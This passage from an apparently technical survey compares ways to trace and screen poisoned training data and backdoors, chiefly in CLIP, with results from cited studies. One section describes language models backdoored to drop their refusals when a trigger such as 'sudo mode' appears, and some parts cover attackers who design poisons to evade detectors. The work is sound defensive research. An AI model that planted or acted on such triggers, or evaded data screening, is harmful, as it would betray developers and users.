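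For each of 100 triggered test images, they ranked the training images and counted how many of the 50 matching poisons were in the top 50. They also computed the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a poison always comes first and 0.5 if the first poison is always in second place:

| Method | Recall in the top 50 | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| InfoLoss (new) | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| RepSim (similarity of internal features) | 0.985 | 1.000 |
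| InfoGain (new) | 0.974 | 0.998 |
| KronInfluence (influence function) | 0.058 | 0.504 |
| Random order | 0.011 | 0.045 |
| GradDot (product of gradients) | 0.010 | 0.217 |
| TRAK | 0.009 | 0.189 |

TRAK's recall was no better than that of a random ranking. But Tailor and colleagues computed TRAK from a single trained model, while its designers average over many models, so the full method might have done better.

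KronInfluence found only about three of the 50 poisons on average, but it often ranked one at or near the top. That could be enough for an investigator checking the first few images to notice the pattern in the corner and then search for it directly.

The search was probably easier than the poisoning rate suggests. If all 50,000 images were ranked at random, the top 50 would contain about 0.1% of the matching poisons, not the reported 1.1%. The 1.1% figure fits a search among about 5,000 images with the same label, which is how the team ran another of its CIFAR-10 experiments.

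InfoLoss estimates how much more uncertain the model would be about the query if a set of examples were missing. Like TRAK, it replaces the network with a linear model on projected gradients. If $v(D)$ is the variance of the predicted output for the query after training on the data $D$, the score of a set $S$ is

$$I(S)=\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{v(D\setminus S)}{v(D)}$$

Suppose 300 poisons all have the same gradient as the query, the clean examples carry no information about the query, and the noise and the variance before training are both 1. The variance after training is then 1/301. Removing one poison raises it to 1/300, for a score of 0.0017. Removing all 300 raises it to 1, for a score of 2.85, almost six times the sum of the 300 separate scores.

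InfoLoss chooses examples one at a time and treats those already chosen as removed. As it chooses more of the poisons, the remaining ones become less redundant, so their scores rise.

### Small scores for well-fitted poisons

Redundancy can't fully explain the results in the table, because RepSim scores each image separately and still found nearly all the poisons. Another cause may be the factor $1-p$ in TRAK, which shrinks the scores of memorised poisons. The gradient of an ordinary classifier's loss contains a similar factor.

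TRAK, GradDot and KronInfluence all include a factor that depends on how well the final model fits each example, and they did badly, while RepSim, InfoLoss and InfoGain did well without it. The results on handwritten letters follow the same pattern. The three scores that failed there also depend on the final model's fit. But cosine similarity cancels the factor by dividing by the length of the gradient, and TracIn includes earlier stages of training, when the model had not yet memorised the poisons.

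This explanation is an inference from the two sets of results, and neither study tested it directly. One could test it by computing TRAK with and without the factor on the same backdoored model. Park and colleagues removed the factor in their experiment on cats and dogs and found that TRAK became less accurate, but that dataset had no planted poisons.

### Language models with several triggers

Influence functions also did worse than feature similarity in language models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned two models with seven billion parameters each, Llama 2 and Mistral, using LoRA. The models learned to refuse harmful requests unless the request ended in a trigger such as "sudo mode". There were three training sets, with one, three and five triggers. For each triggered test request, the researchers checked whether the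 top-ranked training example had the same trigger. They used three influence estimates, one of which leaves out the Hessian:

| Triggers | Expected by chance | Influence, Llama 2 | Influence, Mistral | RepSim, Llama 2 | RepSim, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 72–73% | 79–82% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 25% | 33–52% | 31–39% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 17% | 26–43% | 16–20% | 100% | 95.7% |

The paper does not give chance levels. The ones here assume that requests without a trigger form one category, the same size as the category for each trigger, because Li and colleagues describe the categories as balanced.

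Li and colleagues conclude that influence functions detect a single trigger well but do much worse with several. However, adding triggers also makes the task harder, because each one accounts for a smaller share of the data. On Llama 2, the influence estimates were still 1.6 to 2.6 times as accurate as chance with five triggers, compared with about 1.5 times with one. On Mistral, they did fall to roughly chance. The measure also counts a poison with a different trigger as a mistake, even though someone cleaning the dataset would want to find it.

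Their other experiment, which had no triggers, shows more clearly what happens when harmful examples are rare. The team mixed 20 harmful examples with different numbers of harmless ones and looked for the source of a harmful answer. The influence estimates for Llama 2 ranked a harmful example first at least 92% of the time when half of the data was harmful, but at most 7.3% of the time, no better than chance, when only 8% was.

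A method can rank a harmful example first almost every time and still miss most of the harmful examples. RepSim ranked one first 98% of the time on Llama 2 and 96% on Mistral. But when its ranking was cut off at the number of harmful examples, it had found only 51% of them on Llama 2 and 16% on Mistral.

Li and colleagues blame part of the failure on damping, the constant that influence functions add to the Hessian's diagonal. If this constant is much larger than the rest of the matrix, the inverse mostly just rescales the gradients. That would explain why estimates with and without a Hessian gave similar results. It would also remove the extra weight that the inverse can give to rare directions such as a trigger. But their derivation holds only if the damping is larger than the greatest curvature, and they illustrate it with simulated matrices, not the Hessian of a real language model.

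*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports a similar result for language models, using the trigger "TY" at the start of a request. Gradient-based methods did poorly, which the paper attributes to how similar the poisoned and clean examples were. RepT, a method that traces gradients through the model's internal representations, reached nearly 100% precision.

Tests on planted poisons favour methods that recognise the trigger, because only the training examples that carry it count as correct answers. RepSim may find these examples just because the model represents triggered inputs similarly, without measuring what any of them contributed. That is fine for locating poisons, but it would mislead someone who wants to know which examples the behaviour depends on, since clean examples can matter too.

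### What CLIP makes harder, and what it may make easier

We can only infer how these results would carry over to CLIP. The most obvious difficulty is the lower poisoning rate. *CleanCLIP* (2023) describes backdoors that use 1,500 poisoned images in CC3M, or 0.05%, and 300 have been enough for a partly successful attack. *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023) assumes at most 0.15% for backdoors and 0.05% for targeted poisoning. Among the influence-function tests above, only the one with 20 poisons in CIFAR-10 had a rate this low, and influence functions failed in that test. Even if a score ranked all 300 poisons in the top 1% of CC3M, they would be among 30,000 pairs.

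Random batches probably add noise to attribution scores. In small digit classifiers, where the batch affects only the path that training takes, changing the order of the data made influence functions disagree. In CLIP, the batch also determines which wrong answers each pair is compared against. Averaging over several models and random batches should help, but it did not make influence functions reliable for the digit classifiers.

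In CIFAR-10, all the poisons for one trigger had the same wrong label, whereas poisons for CLIP usually have many different captions. The gradient of a poisoned pair therefore depends partly on caption details unrelated to the query, such as a kitchen table or a market stall. This could lower the scores of poisons whose captions are far from "a photo of a banana".

But the poisoned captions usually all name the target, which may make the search much easier. An investigator who sees triggered images classified as bananas can first select the pairs whose captions mention bananas, then rank only those. If CC3M had 3,000 clean captions that mention bananas, the 300 poisons would make up 9% of the selection instead of 0.01% of the dataset. This resembles searching among images with the same label in CIFAR-10, where RepSim found 98.5% of the poisons. The selection would miss any poison whose caption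 describes the target without naming it, so it should also include synonyms and related phrases.

Similarity between images may also work well within such a selection. Carlini and Terzis found that their backdoored CLIP model placed triggered images close together, which RepSim relies on. Clean pictures of bananas could also be close to a triggered query, because the attack pulls triggered images towards the same captions. But in CIFAR-10, clean images of the target class could have outranked the poisons in the same way, and they mostly didn't.

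A direct test would be feasible. Researchers could plant 300 known poisons in CC3M, train a few CLIP models on it, and check how many of the poisons TRAK, ECIF and plain image similarity each rank in their top 300 for a set of triggered images. They should run each method on the full dataset and then on only the pairs whose captions mention the target, because searching the captions might account for most of the success. They should also report TRAK with and without the factor $1-p$, and ECIF's plain and relative scores separately, since the relative score may not penalise memorised poisons.

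## Corrected attribution methods for tracing a known misbehaviour

If attribution methods miss poisons because the model has learned them too well, one remedy is to ignore the length of a training example's gradient and use only its direction. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) do this in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*. Other methods change the query, search for training examples that support one another, or discard clusters of examples until only those causing the misbehaviour are left. The experiments with these methods used ordinary classifiers, and the CLIP versions proposed below are untested.

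### Dividing out the gradient's length

Influence functions, TracIn and representer points all multiply a training example's score by the derivative of its loss with respect to the model's output. In a two-class classifier this derivative has size $1-p$, the factor that also shrinks TRAK's scores for memorised poisons. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this shrinking a low-loss penalty. They prove that a lower loss always means a smaller derivative for common losses with a single output, but there are exceptions with more than two classes.

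Suppose the query's gradient has length 1. A poisoned example's gradient has length 0.01 and a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the query's gradient, while a clean example's gradient has length 1 and a similarity of 0.1. The inner products are 0.009 and 0.1, so the clean example ranks first. Dividing each inner product by the length of the example's gradient gives 0.9 and 0.1, so the poisoned example ranks first.

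Hammoudeh and Lowd showed the problem with a deliberately easy task. They trained a classifier on 10,000 photos of frogs and airplanes, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". Without the zeros, the model's answers on new zeros were close to random, and with them it always chose "airplane". No standard method consistently ranked the training zeros among the five most influential examples for a new zero, and influence functions put frogs at the top. The zeros' losses were generally several orders of magnitude below those of the photos. After normalisation, every method consistently ranked only zeros in the top five.

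Their preferred score, GAS (gradient aggregated similarity), applies this correction to TracIn:

$$\mathrm{GAS}(z,q)=\sum_t \frac{\eta_t}{b}\,\frac{g_t(z)^\top g_t(q)}{\lVert g_t(z)\rVert\,\lVert g_t(q)\rVert}$$

Here $g_t(z)$ and $g_t(q)$ are the loss gradients of the training example and the query at checkpoint $t$, $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, and $b$ is the batch size. GAS needs the training data, a query and several saved checkpoints, but no Hessian. The relative score in ECIF makes a similar correction but divides by the length of the estimated parameter change, which requires the Hessian.

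A second version, GAS-L, normalises each layer separately. In one image classifier, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the query gradient's length, so they could obscure a trigger that mainly affected the layers in between.

To remove an attack, Hammoudeh and Lowd score the training set, delete the examples with unusually high scores, retrain, and repeat until the model classifies the query correctly. With GAS, the averages were:

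| Attack | Poisons | Poisoning rate | Poisons removed | Clean examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 30 per digit | 1% | 98.4% | 0.07% |
| Image backdoor | 150 | 1.5% | 87.6% | 0.50% |
| Text poisoning | 50 | 0.07% | 99.6% | 0.02% |
| Clean-label image poisoning | 50 | 0.2% | 65.1% | 0.02% |

The text result is the most encouraging for CLIP, because the model was a transformer with 125 million parameters and the poisoning rate was only seven times the 0.01% that can backdoor CLIP. GAS removed nearly all of the 50 poisons and only about 13 clean sentences. The same share of clean examples in CC3M would be about 600 pairs, which someone could review in an afternoon.

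The procedure runs until the attack fails on the chosen query, so its effect on other triggered inputs is a fairer measure of how well it works. Cleaning with one query lowered the speech backdoor's overall success rate from 100% to 4.7% and the image backdoor's from 90.5% to 11.9%.

Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested GAS against an attacker who knows about it and designs clean-label poisons to score low. This lowered the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, from 0.73 to 0.68. More worryingly, for three of the four pairs of classes, the procedure removed only 18–36% of the poisons before the model classified the query correctly. The rest stayed in the training set, where they could still help a later attack.

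#### A CLIP version of GAS

The low-loss penalty could be much harsher in CLIP. For the image-to-caption half of a pair's loss, the gradient is

$$\nabla\ell_i=\frac{1-p_{ii}}{\tau}\Big(\sum_{j\neq i}w_j\nabla s_{ij}-\nabla s_{ii}\Big),\qquad w_j=\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ii}}$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the model picks caption $j$ for image $i$, and the weights $w_j$ add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.01, a pair whose own caption beats its only close rival by 0.1 in similarity has a factor $1-p_{ii}$ of about 0.00005. For a pair that the model still gets wrong, the factor can be close to 1.

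Normalising removes this factor but not the weights inside the brackets. At such a low temperature, the closest wrong caption gets nearly all the weight, so the direction of the gradient depends on which captions are in the batch. A poisoned pair could score high in one batch and low in the next. Comparing every pair with the same set of captions and images, or averaging over several batches, should make the scores more stable.

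This version would cover only a pair's positive role, which is probably enough for finding poisons.

It is safer to leave CLIP's temperature out of the layer-by-layer version. The temperature is a learned parameter, and if the code treats it as a layer, normalising its single-number gradient gives 1 or −1. At each checkpoint, the temperature would then raise or lower every pair's score by as much as a whole layer of the network can, for reasons unrelated to the trigger.

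It also isn't certain that poisoned pairs in CLIP have small gradients. Their captions vary, and the backdoor on CC3M worked only half the time, so the model may fit many of them poorly. Researchers could settle this by planting poisons and comparing gradient lengths before they build anything more elaborate. If the poisons' gradients are about as long as those of clean pairs, normalising them would help little.

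#### Is the query really an attack?

GAS can also help decide whether a misclassification deserves tracing. Hammoudeh and Lowd reason that if an attack uses few poisons, each must have an unusually strong influence on the query, whereas an ordinary prediction depends on many weak influences. They subtract the median from a query's scores, divide by a measure of spread that outliers barely affect, and check how extreme the $\kappa$-th largest value is. Ranking test inputs by this value separated the attacked ones almost perfectly for three of the attacks. For clean-label image poisoning, the attacked image usually ranked first.

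A check like this would be valuable because CLIP models make many ordinary errors. One could run it on the suspicious image and on a few hundred of those errors. But an attack with fewer than $\kappa$ poisons is hard to detect, and three pairs can be enough for targeted poisoning. Web data also contain large groups of near-duplicates, such as CC3M's birthday cakes, which could produce the same pattern without an attacker.

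### Changing the query's label

*Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024, a different team from the one that tested influence functions on language models) uses the usual influence function but measures how each training example's score changes when the query changes. It requires the trained model, the training data and one affected test image. The method makes several altered copies of that image, each with a random wrong label and a standard distortion such as blurring, rotation or a colour change. A poisoned example that pushed the original image towards the attacker's label should work against the new labels, so its score should fall sharply.

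In the notation used so far, let $a(z)$ be the attribution of training example $z$ for the original query and $a_j(z)$ its attribution for altered copy $j$. With $n_b$ copies, the rule is to flag $z$ if

$$\#\{\,j : a_j(z)-a(z)<c\,\}\;\ge\; n_b-n_{\text{tol}}$$

The threshold $c$ is zero or negative, and $n_{\text{tol}}$ is the number of exceptions allowed, usually one. The paper's influence formula has the opposite sign, which would make a poison's score rise instead of fall. The paper's list of steps also requires more than $n_b-n_{\text{tol}}$ collapses, which is impossible when $n_{\text{tol}}=0$, a value the team tried.

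The rule is another way to avoid the small-gradient problem if the threshold $c$ is 0, because then only the sign of each difference matters. A short training gradient shrinks $a_j(z)$ and $a(z)$ by the same factor, so it can't change the sign. With a negative threshold, the gradient's length matters again. Li and colleagues say that zero generally works as a starting point, although they searched values down to −100.

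Changing the label also strengthens the query's signal. If the model gives the attacker's label a probability of 0.99, the derivative of the original query's loss with respect to that label's output has size 0.01. Changing the query's label raises this to 0.99. The difference $a_j(z)-a(z)$ therefore depends mostly on how strongly $z$ works against the new label, and hardly at all on the original score.

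#### Results against EK-FAC and TRAK

The team poisoned 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. In CIFAR-100 they poisoned 125, except with BadNet, which didn't work with fewer than 350. BadNet puts a small patch in the corner of an image and changes its label. The frequency trigger adds a faint pattern over the whole image and also changes the label. Witches' Brew is a clean-label attack that targets a single test image and needs no trigger at test time.

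The baselines were TRAK and EK-FAC, an influence function with an efficient approximation of the Hessian, on which Δ-Influence is built. Each cell gives recall and then precision:

| Dataset and attack | TRAK | EK-FAC | Δ-Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, frequency trigger | 70.6% / 1.4% | 100% / 2.9% | 100% / 13.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 49.8% / 1.0% | 17.4% / 0.8% | 19.4% / 3.3% |
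| CIFAR-10, BadNet | 93.6% / 1.9% | 67.1% / 2.8% | 99.1% / 17.6% |
| CIFAR-100, frequency trigger | 96.8% / 0.5% | 96.8% / 0.9% | 100% / 2.9% |
| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 48.0% / 0.2% | 47.2% / 0.4% | 62.4% / 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100, BadNet | 100% / 1.4% | 70.0% / 3.2% | 96.9% / 37.3% |

TRAK flagged about half of the training set nearly every time, so its recall is less impressive than it looks. For Witches' Brew, it did no better than picking half of the images at random. For BadNet on CIFAR-100, TRAK flagged every poison but had an AUC of only 0.58, so the poisons must have ranked in the top half without being near the top. This would be expected if their scores had the right sign but were very small.

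Retraining without the images that Δ-Influence flagged brought the attack's success rate below 5% in all six cases. Retraining without those that EK-FAC flagged did so in three, and no other baseline did better.

The precision is still low. By these figures, Δ-Influence flagged about 1% to 8% of the clean images. In CC3M, that would be roughly 34,000 to 250,000 clean pairs mixed in with 300 poisons. Li and colleagues also tuned the thresholds of all the methods on a validation set, using measures of detection accuracy. This requires known poisoned examples, which an investigator would seldom have.

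When Li and colleagues tested their method on the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10, removing the flagged images ended the attack, although they included only 19.4% of the poisons. Removing the other 80.6% left the attack at full strength. Li and colleagues conclude that a few poisons caused nearly all of the attack's effect. But the flagged set also contained about 2,800 clean images, some of which may have contributed to the misclassification, while the comparison removed only poisons. Removing just the 97 flagged poisons would have distinguished between the two explanations.

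#### Which changes matter, and which query to use

Changing only the label found almost as many BadNet poisons on CIFAR-10 as the full method (97.5%), but precision dropped from 17.6% to 4.0%. Changing only the image lowered recall to 68.9%. Most of the detection therefore comes from changing the label, and distorting the image mainly reduces the number of clean images flagged by mistake.

Using more test images as queries also helps. On ImageNette, a collection of larger photographs in ten classes, Li and colleagues traced several affected test images and kept only the training images flagged for all of them. For BadNet, precision rose from 49.0% with one test image to 66.7% with five, and recall stayed at 100%. Using ten gave almost no further improvement. The poisoning rate was about 10%, which makes high precision much easier to achieve.

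An investigator who has already found one poisoned training example might use it as the query. Li and colleagues tried this with Witches' Brew. On CIFAR-10, recall fell to 8.4% and the attack still worked, while on CIFAR-100, recall rose to 84.0% and the attack no longer worked. They think a training poison can work as a query when the same trigger appears in training and at test time, as in most backdoors. The misclassified image is still the safer choice because it is the failure that needs explaining.

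#### A CLIP version of Δ-Influence

CLIP has no labels to change, but one can pair the triggered image with random captions. If the original query matches a patched street scene to "a photo of a banana", the altered queries would match distorted copies of the scene to captions such as "a red bicycle" or "a woman at a desk". Training on a poisoned pair should strengthen the first match and weaken the others. Every altered query uses the same training-pair gradients, so extra captions would add little computation.

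Random captions that resemble the target would hide the attack, as they do among TRAK's comparison captions, so the investigator should discard them. Some distortions could also damage the trigger (a change of colour may erase a filter-like one, for instance), so it would be wise to check that each distorted image still matches "banana" before giving it a new caption.

Clean banana pairs are a bigger worry because they share the word "banana" with the original query, so their scores may also drop sharply when that word is removed. Adding more random captions may not solve this, because every comparison subtracts the same original score $a(z)$, so a clean pair with a high original score can fail all of them.

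A second query could separate the two groups. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* describes a similar problem, in which honest participants with many examples of the target class scored as high as the attackers. Its method computes a second score from an unaffected input with the same target label. Honest participants with many such examples score high on both inputs, while attackers score high only on the first. In three attacks on CIFAR-10, using the misclassified input alone wrongly flagged 11–13% of honest participants, and adding the second input reduced this to zero. For the second input, an image of random noise worked almost as well as a real one.

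For CLIP, the second query could match "a photo of a banana" to either a real photo of a banana or the same street scene without the patch. Clean banana pairs should support that match, and patched pairs should support it much less. The evidence comes from scores for whole participants, who each contributed many examples, so scores for single pairs would be noisier.

Time is also a constraint. Detection on ImageNette usually took half an hour on one GPU for the Witches' Brew attack. The 947 poisons were about a tenth of the training set, so it held about 9,500 images. At that speed, three million pairs would take nearly a week, and probably longer with a CLIP model, which is larger than the network in that experiment.

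### Finding examples that support one another

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) question whether poisons differ from other data at all. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and kept the correct label, "cat". The trained model then became more likely to predict "cat" when a hat was added to a picture from another class. The poisoned examples were correctly labelled, and a cat in a hat is a plausible picture. Such triggers can also exist without an attacker. For example, adding a tennis ball to a photo can make an ordinary ImageNet model predict "tennis ball".

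They conclude that nobody can detect backdoors without assuming something about the data or the attack. This is a problem mainly for someone who has no misclassified images to use as a query. An investigator who has them already knows which feature causes trouble, whether it is a checkerboard or a hat, and can look for the pairs that taught the model that feature. The search can't show that anyone planted those pairs on purpose. To show that, the investigator needs records of where the pairs came from.

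Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. To define strength, they train models on random subsets of the data and measure $g(k)$, the average output on examples with a given feature when the subset contains $k$ training examples with that feature. The feature's strength at $k$ is $g(k+1)-g(k)$, the gain from adding one more such example. If a backdoor succeeds, the output is low at $k=0$ and high at the largest $k$, so the trigger must be strong somewhere in between.

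Nobody knows in advance which examples have the trigger, so they estimate the strength of every possible group at once. For each training example $z$, they fit a datamodel, a linear formula that predicts the output on $z$ from the list of examples in the subset. Its weight $W_{iz}$ estimates how much training on example $i$ helps the model on example $z$. The strength of a group $G$ among $n$ examples is approximately

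$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{z\in G}\Big(\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G}W_{iz}-\frac{1}{n-|G|}\sum_{i\notin G}W_{iz}\Big)$$

A group's strength is high when its members help one another much more than outsiders help them. Finding the strongest group exactly is infeasible, so the search starts with a random group and swaps members in and out as long as the strength keeps rising. This is repeated 1,000 times for each of several group sizes. Examples that appear in many of the resulting groups get high scores.

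The new method was tested against eight attacks on CIFAR-10, with poisoning rates between 1.5% and 10%. The AUC of its scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.96. In most tests, the top-scoring 10% of the data was removed. After retraining, accuracy on triggered images was at least 83% in every test, compared with 11% to 76% before. Accuracy on clean images fell by about 1.6 to 3.3 points. An earlier method, Inverse Self-Paced Learning, did about as well in seven of the eight tests and reduced clean accuracy less. In the eighth, a clean-label attack, accuracy on triggered images was 71% with the earlier method and 85% with the new one.

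The method failed when 5% of the images were poisoned and the subsets were random halves of the data. Each half contained so many poisons that one more made no difference, a case of the redundancy described earlier. The trigger's measured strength was close to zero, and even when the team used the true list of poisons, its estimated strength separated them from clean images with an AUC of only 0.61. With subsets of 30%, the AUC rose to 0.99. The assumption that a trigger is strong at some subset size was correct, but halves were too large to measure that strength. This supports the earlier suggestion that smaller subsets could help TRAK with a backdoor.

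#### A CLIP version with a query

Each test used 100,000 models. Applying the method directly to CLIP is infeasible, because training that many CLIP models on random halves of CC3M would take about five million GPU-hours, and the matrix $W$ would have nine trillion entries.

Knowing the target makes the problem much smaller. If 3,000 clean captions and 300 poisoned ones mention bananas, the matrix for those pairs has about 11 million entries, and TRAK could estimate them from far fewer models. All the pairs would support one another through the word "banana", but only the poisoned pairs would also share the patch. The investigator could search for the group with the strongest mutual support and then check whether its members also support the triggered query.

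This relies on TRAK being accurate for poisons, which the tests above give little reason to expect. Stock photos of the same fruit with nearly identical captions might also support one another more strongly than the poisons do. The triggered query gives some protection against this, since stock photos should have no particular effect on a patched street scene. A clean-label attack would be harder to trace, because its poisons differ from ordinary banana pairs only in the patch.

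### Pruning clusters until the guilty ones remain

Given a misclassified input, Poison Forensics (Shan et al.) repeatedly clusters the training examples and removes the clusters that seem not to be responsible, until the remaining examples explain the misclassification. Judging whole clusters suits backdoors because it partly avoids the problem of redundancy among the poisoned examples.

A CLIP version could begin with the pairs whose captions mention the target and cluster them by image embedding. Carlini and Terzis's backdoored model embedded patched images close together, so many of the poisons might fall in the same cluster. The investigator would then remove one cluster at a time, retrain, and test the triggered query. If the attack still works, the investigator would treat that cluster as clean and leave it out of later rounds.

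This test can fail when the data contains more poisons than the backdoor needs. Suppose the 300 poisons fall evenly into two clusters and 150 are enough for a working backdoor. Removing the first cluster leaves the attack intact, so the investigator judges that cluster clean. Removing the second as well ends the attack, so the investigator flags only the second. Recall is then 50%, and a new model trained without the second cluster would still have the backdoor. To fix this, the investigator can put back all the pairs judged clean, retrain without the flagged cluster, and repeat the search if the attack returns.

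Each test would need a full training run. Fine-tuning would be quicker, but the suspect model has already learned the backdoor and may keep it after the poisons are removed. Fine-tuning may still be usable for a first pass, with full retraining kept for the last few clusters.

Some independent evidence on Poison Forensics and GAS comes from federated learning, where *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients* compares them with a new method. Both had access to every participant's training data, which gave them an advantage. A clustering step turned the GAS scores into decisions about participants. In one kind of backdoor attack, with a fifth of the participants malicious, the error rates were:

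| Dataset | Honest participants accused, Poison Forensics | Attackers missed, Poison Forensics | Honest participants accused, GAS | Attackers missed, GAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.5% | 0% | 12.5% | 0% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 12.5% | 0% | 41.3% | 95% |
| Sentiment140 (short texts) | 1.3% | 0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| ImageNet-Fruits | 37.5% | 50% | 31.3% | 75% |

GAS did far worse on digits and fruit than its designers' own tests suggested. The added clustering step, or the way the comparison judged participants by their share of suspicious examples, may explain part of this. But the participants also had very uneven mixtures of classes, and the paper says both methods get weaker in ordinary, centralised training when the data are unbalanced. Captions scraped from the web are extremely unbalanced, with some subjects appearing in a large share and others in only a handful. Any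 test of these methods on CLIP should therefore include both common and rare targets.

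## Screening the data when no misbehaviour is known

A developer who has just downloaded three million pairs has no misclassified image to use as a query, so the methods in the previous section don't apply. Screening has to rely on some general difference between poisoned and clean pairs.

Two ways of telling poisoned pairs from clean ones have produced good results. One is to train a CLIP model on the suspect data and look for images that end up far from everything else in the model, as poisoned images do. The other is to use an existing CLIP model to compare each pair with its neighbours before training.

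### Looking for isolated images

Huang and colleagues train an ordinary CLIP model on the suspect data, including any poisoned pairs. They then use the model to embed a random batch of 2,048 pairs and measure the distance from each image's embedding to all the other image and caption embeddings in the batch. They treat an image with few close neighbours as suspicious.

Their simplest score is the k-distance, the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour, with $k=16$ by default. Its weakness is that some regions of the embedding space are thinly populated for harmless reasons. A photo of an obscure machine may have a large k-distance, but so will the few other machines near it. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) allows for this by comparing an image's k-distance with those of its neighbours:

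$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in \mathrm{NN}_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

Here $d_k(q)$ is the k-distance of image $q$, and $\mathrm{NN}_k(q)$ is the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours. If an image has a k-distance of 0.8 and its neighbours each have 0.4, its SLOF is 2. The obscure machine scores about 1, because its neighbours are as isolated as it is.

How much emptier a region is when the radius doubles depends on the number of dimensions. On a line, a ball of twice the radius covers twice the length, but in three dimensions it covers eight times the volume. Dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO) therefore raises each ratio to the power of the local dimension $\ell(o)$, which it estimates from how fast the number of points grows with distance from the neighbour $o$:

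$$\mathrm{DAO}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in \mathrm{NN}_k(q)}\left(\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}\right)^{\ell(o)}$$

The image in the example gets a DAO score of $2^3=8$ if its local dimension is 3. SLOF is the special case of DAO in which every local dimension is 1. If the local dimension is similar everywhere, raising the ratios to that power will hardly change the order of the images, which may be why SLOF and DAO give nearly the same results in most tests.

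### Why rare poisons look isolated

Poisoned pairs are isolated even though a successful backdoor pulls triggered images into a cluster. Huang and colleagues explain that this cluster lies far from the clean data and that a random batch seldom contains much of it. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a poisoned pair has an 81% chance of being the only one in its batch of 2,048, in which case its 16th nearest neighbour is a distant clean example.

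Searching within a batch may therefore help detection as well as save time. In a search through the whole dataset, all 16 of a poisoned image's nearest neighbours could be other poisons, which would make the image look quite ordinary.

However, isolation within the batch can't fully explain these results. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a batch contains about 20 poisons, usually enough to supply all 16 of a poison's nearest neighbours, yet the AUC was 1.00 for k-distance, SLOF and DAO. At 5%, with about 100 poisons per batch, the AUC was at least 0.996. Triggered images must therefore lie further from one another than clean images lie from their own neighbours, at least in this model.

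At a poisoning rate of 10%, the AUC fell to 0.63 for SLOF, 0.65 for DAO and 0.95 for k-distance. Raising $k$ from 16 to 256 brought all three back above 0.999. A batch at this rate contains about 205 poisons, so a poison's 256 nearest neighbours can't all be poisons. At ordinary rates, performance was stable for every $k$ between 16 and 256, so a defender who doesn't know the rate loses little by choosing 256. A 10% rate is unlikely in a web scrape anyway.

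The local dimension also works as a score by itself, but not reliably. Its AUC was 0.99 at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, 0.70 at 0.1%, and almost zero at 1%. An AUC near zero means the ranking is almost perfectly reversed, which doesn't help someone who doesn't know which end of the list to delete.

### Results by trigger and by encoder

Huang and colleagues tested ten attacks on the 2.3 million CC3M pairs that they could still download. They used two image encoders, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16. The table gives the AUC of k-distance and DAO for each:

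| Attack | ResNet-50, k-distance | ResNet-50, DAO | ViT-B/16, k-distance | ViT-B/16, DAO | ASR on ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.9975 | 0.9986 | 0.9848 | 0.9527 | 99.8% |
| Clean-label patch | 0.9675 | 0.9706 | 0.6922 | 0.7082 | 19.0% |
| Photo filter ("Nashville") | 0.9951 | 0.9962 | 0.9906 | 0.9683 | 41.4% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 0.9982 | 0.9985 | 0.9845 | 0.9559 | 12.2% |
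| Blended cartoon picture | 0.9982 | 0.9988 | 0.9968 | 0.8450 | 95.8% |
| Periodic pattern (SIG) | 0.9967 | 0.9969 | 0.9933 | 0.9606 | 82.9% |
| Generated trigger (BLTO) | 0.9985 | 0.9986 | 0.9124 | 0.9434 | 13.2% |
| Three triggers, one target | 0.9959 | 0.9967 | 0.9550 | 0.9661 | 28.5% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 0.9850 | 0.9876 | 0.7828 | 0.8681 | 36.2% |
| Targeted poisoning | 0.9996 | 0.9996 | 0.9571 | 0.9816 | 100% |

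The poisoning rate was 0.01% for targeted poisoning, 0.07% for the clean-label patch and 0.1% for most other attacks. The ordinary patch needed 0.01% on ResNet-50 but 0.1% on the transformer.

With ResNet-50, every AUC is about 0.97 or higher. AUCs are lower with the transformer for every attack, and only about 0.70 for the clean-label patch. This may be partly because the transformer hardly learned that backdoor, and a trigger that has no effect on the model can't show up in its embeddings. But the transformer also hardly learned the warping trigger, and k-distance still reached 0.98 on it. DAO has the stronger theoretical justification, but plain k-distance scored higher on most of the single triggers with this encoder.

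Huang and colleagues suggest screening the data with a ResNet-50 and then training any encoder on the cleaned data. That seems sensible, though it adds a training run.

Clean-label poisons are the hardest to detect, even with ResNet-50. The picture does show the banana its caption describes, so the model can match the two without the patch, and training does less to move the picture away from other bananas. To catch 95% of these poisons, a SLOF screen would also flag 11% of the clean pairs, or about 258,000 pairs in this version of CC3M. For ordinary patch poisons, it would flag 0.25%, or about 6,000 pairs.

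The results carried over to other datasets, though some scores were lower. On Conceptual 12M, SLOF's AUC was 0.995 for the patch and 0.90 for the clean-label patch. On RedCaps, a collection of captioned Reddit images, the figures were 0.94 and 0.89.

The team also tested an attacker who knows about the detector and trains the model with a penalty on high SLOF scores for the poisons. Detection improved slightly. This is weak reassurance, because the simulated attacker controls the training run, while a real attacker would have to get the same effect through the choice of images and captions.

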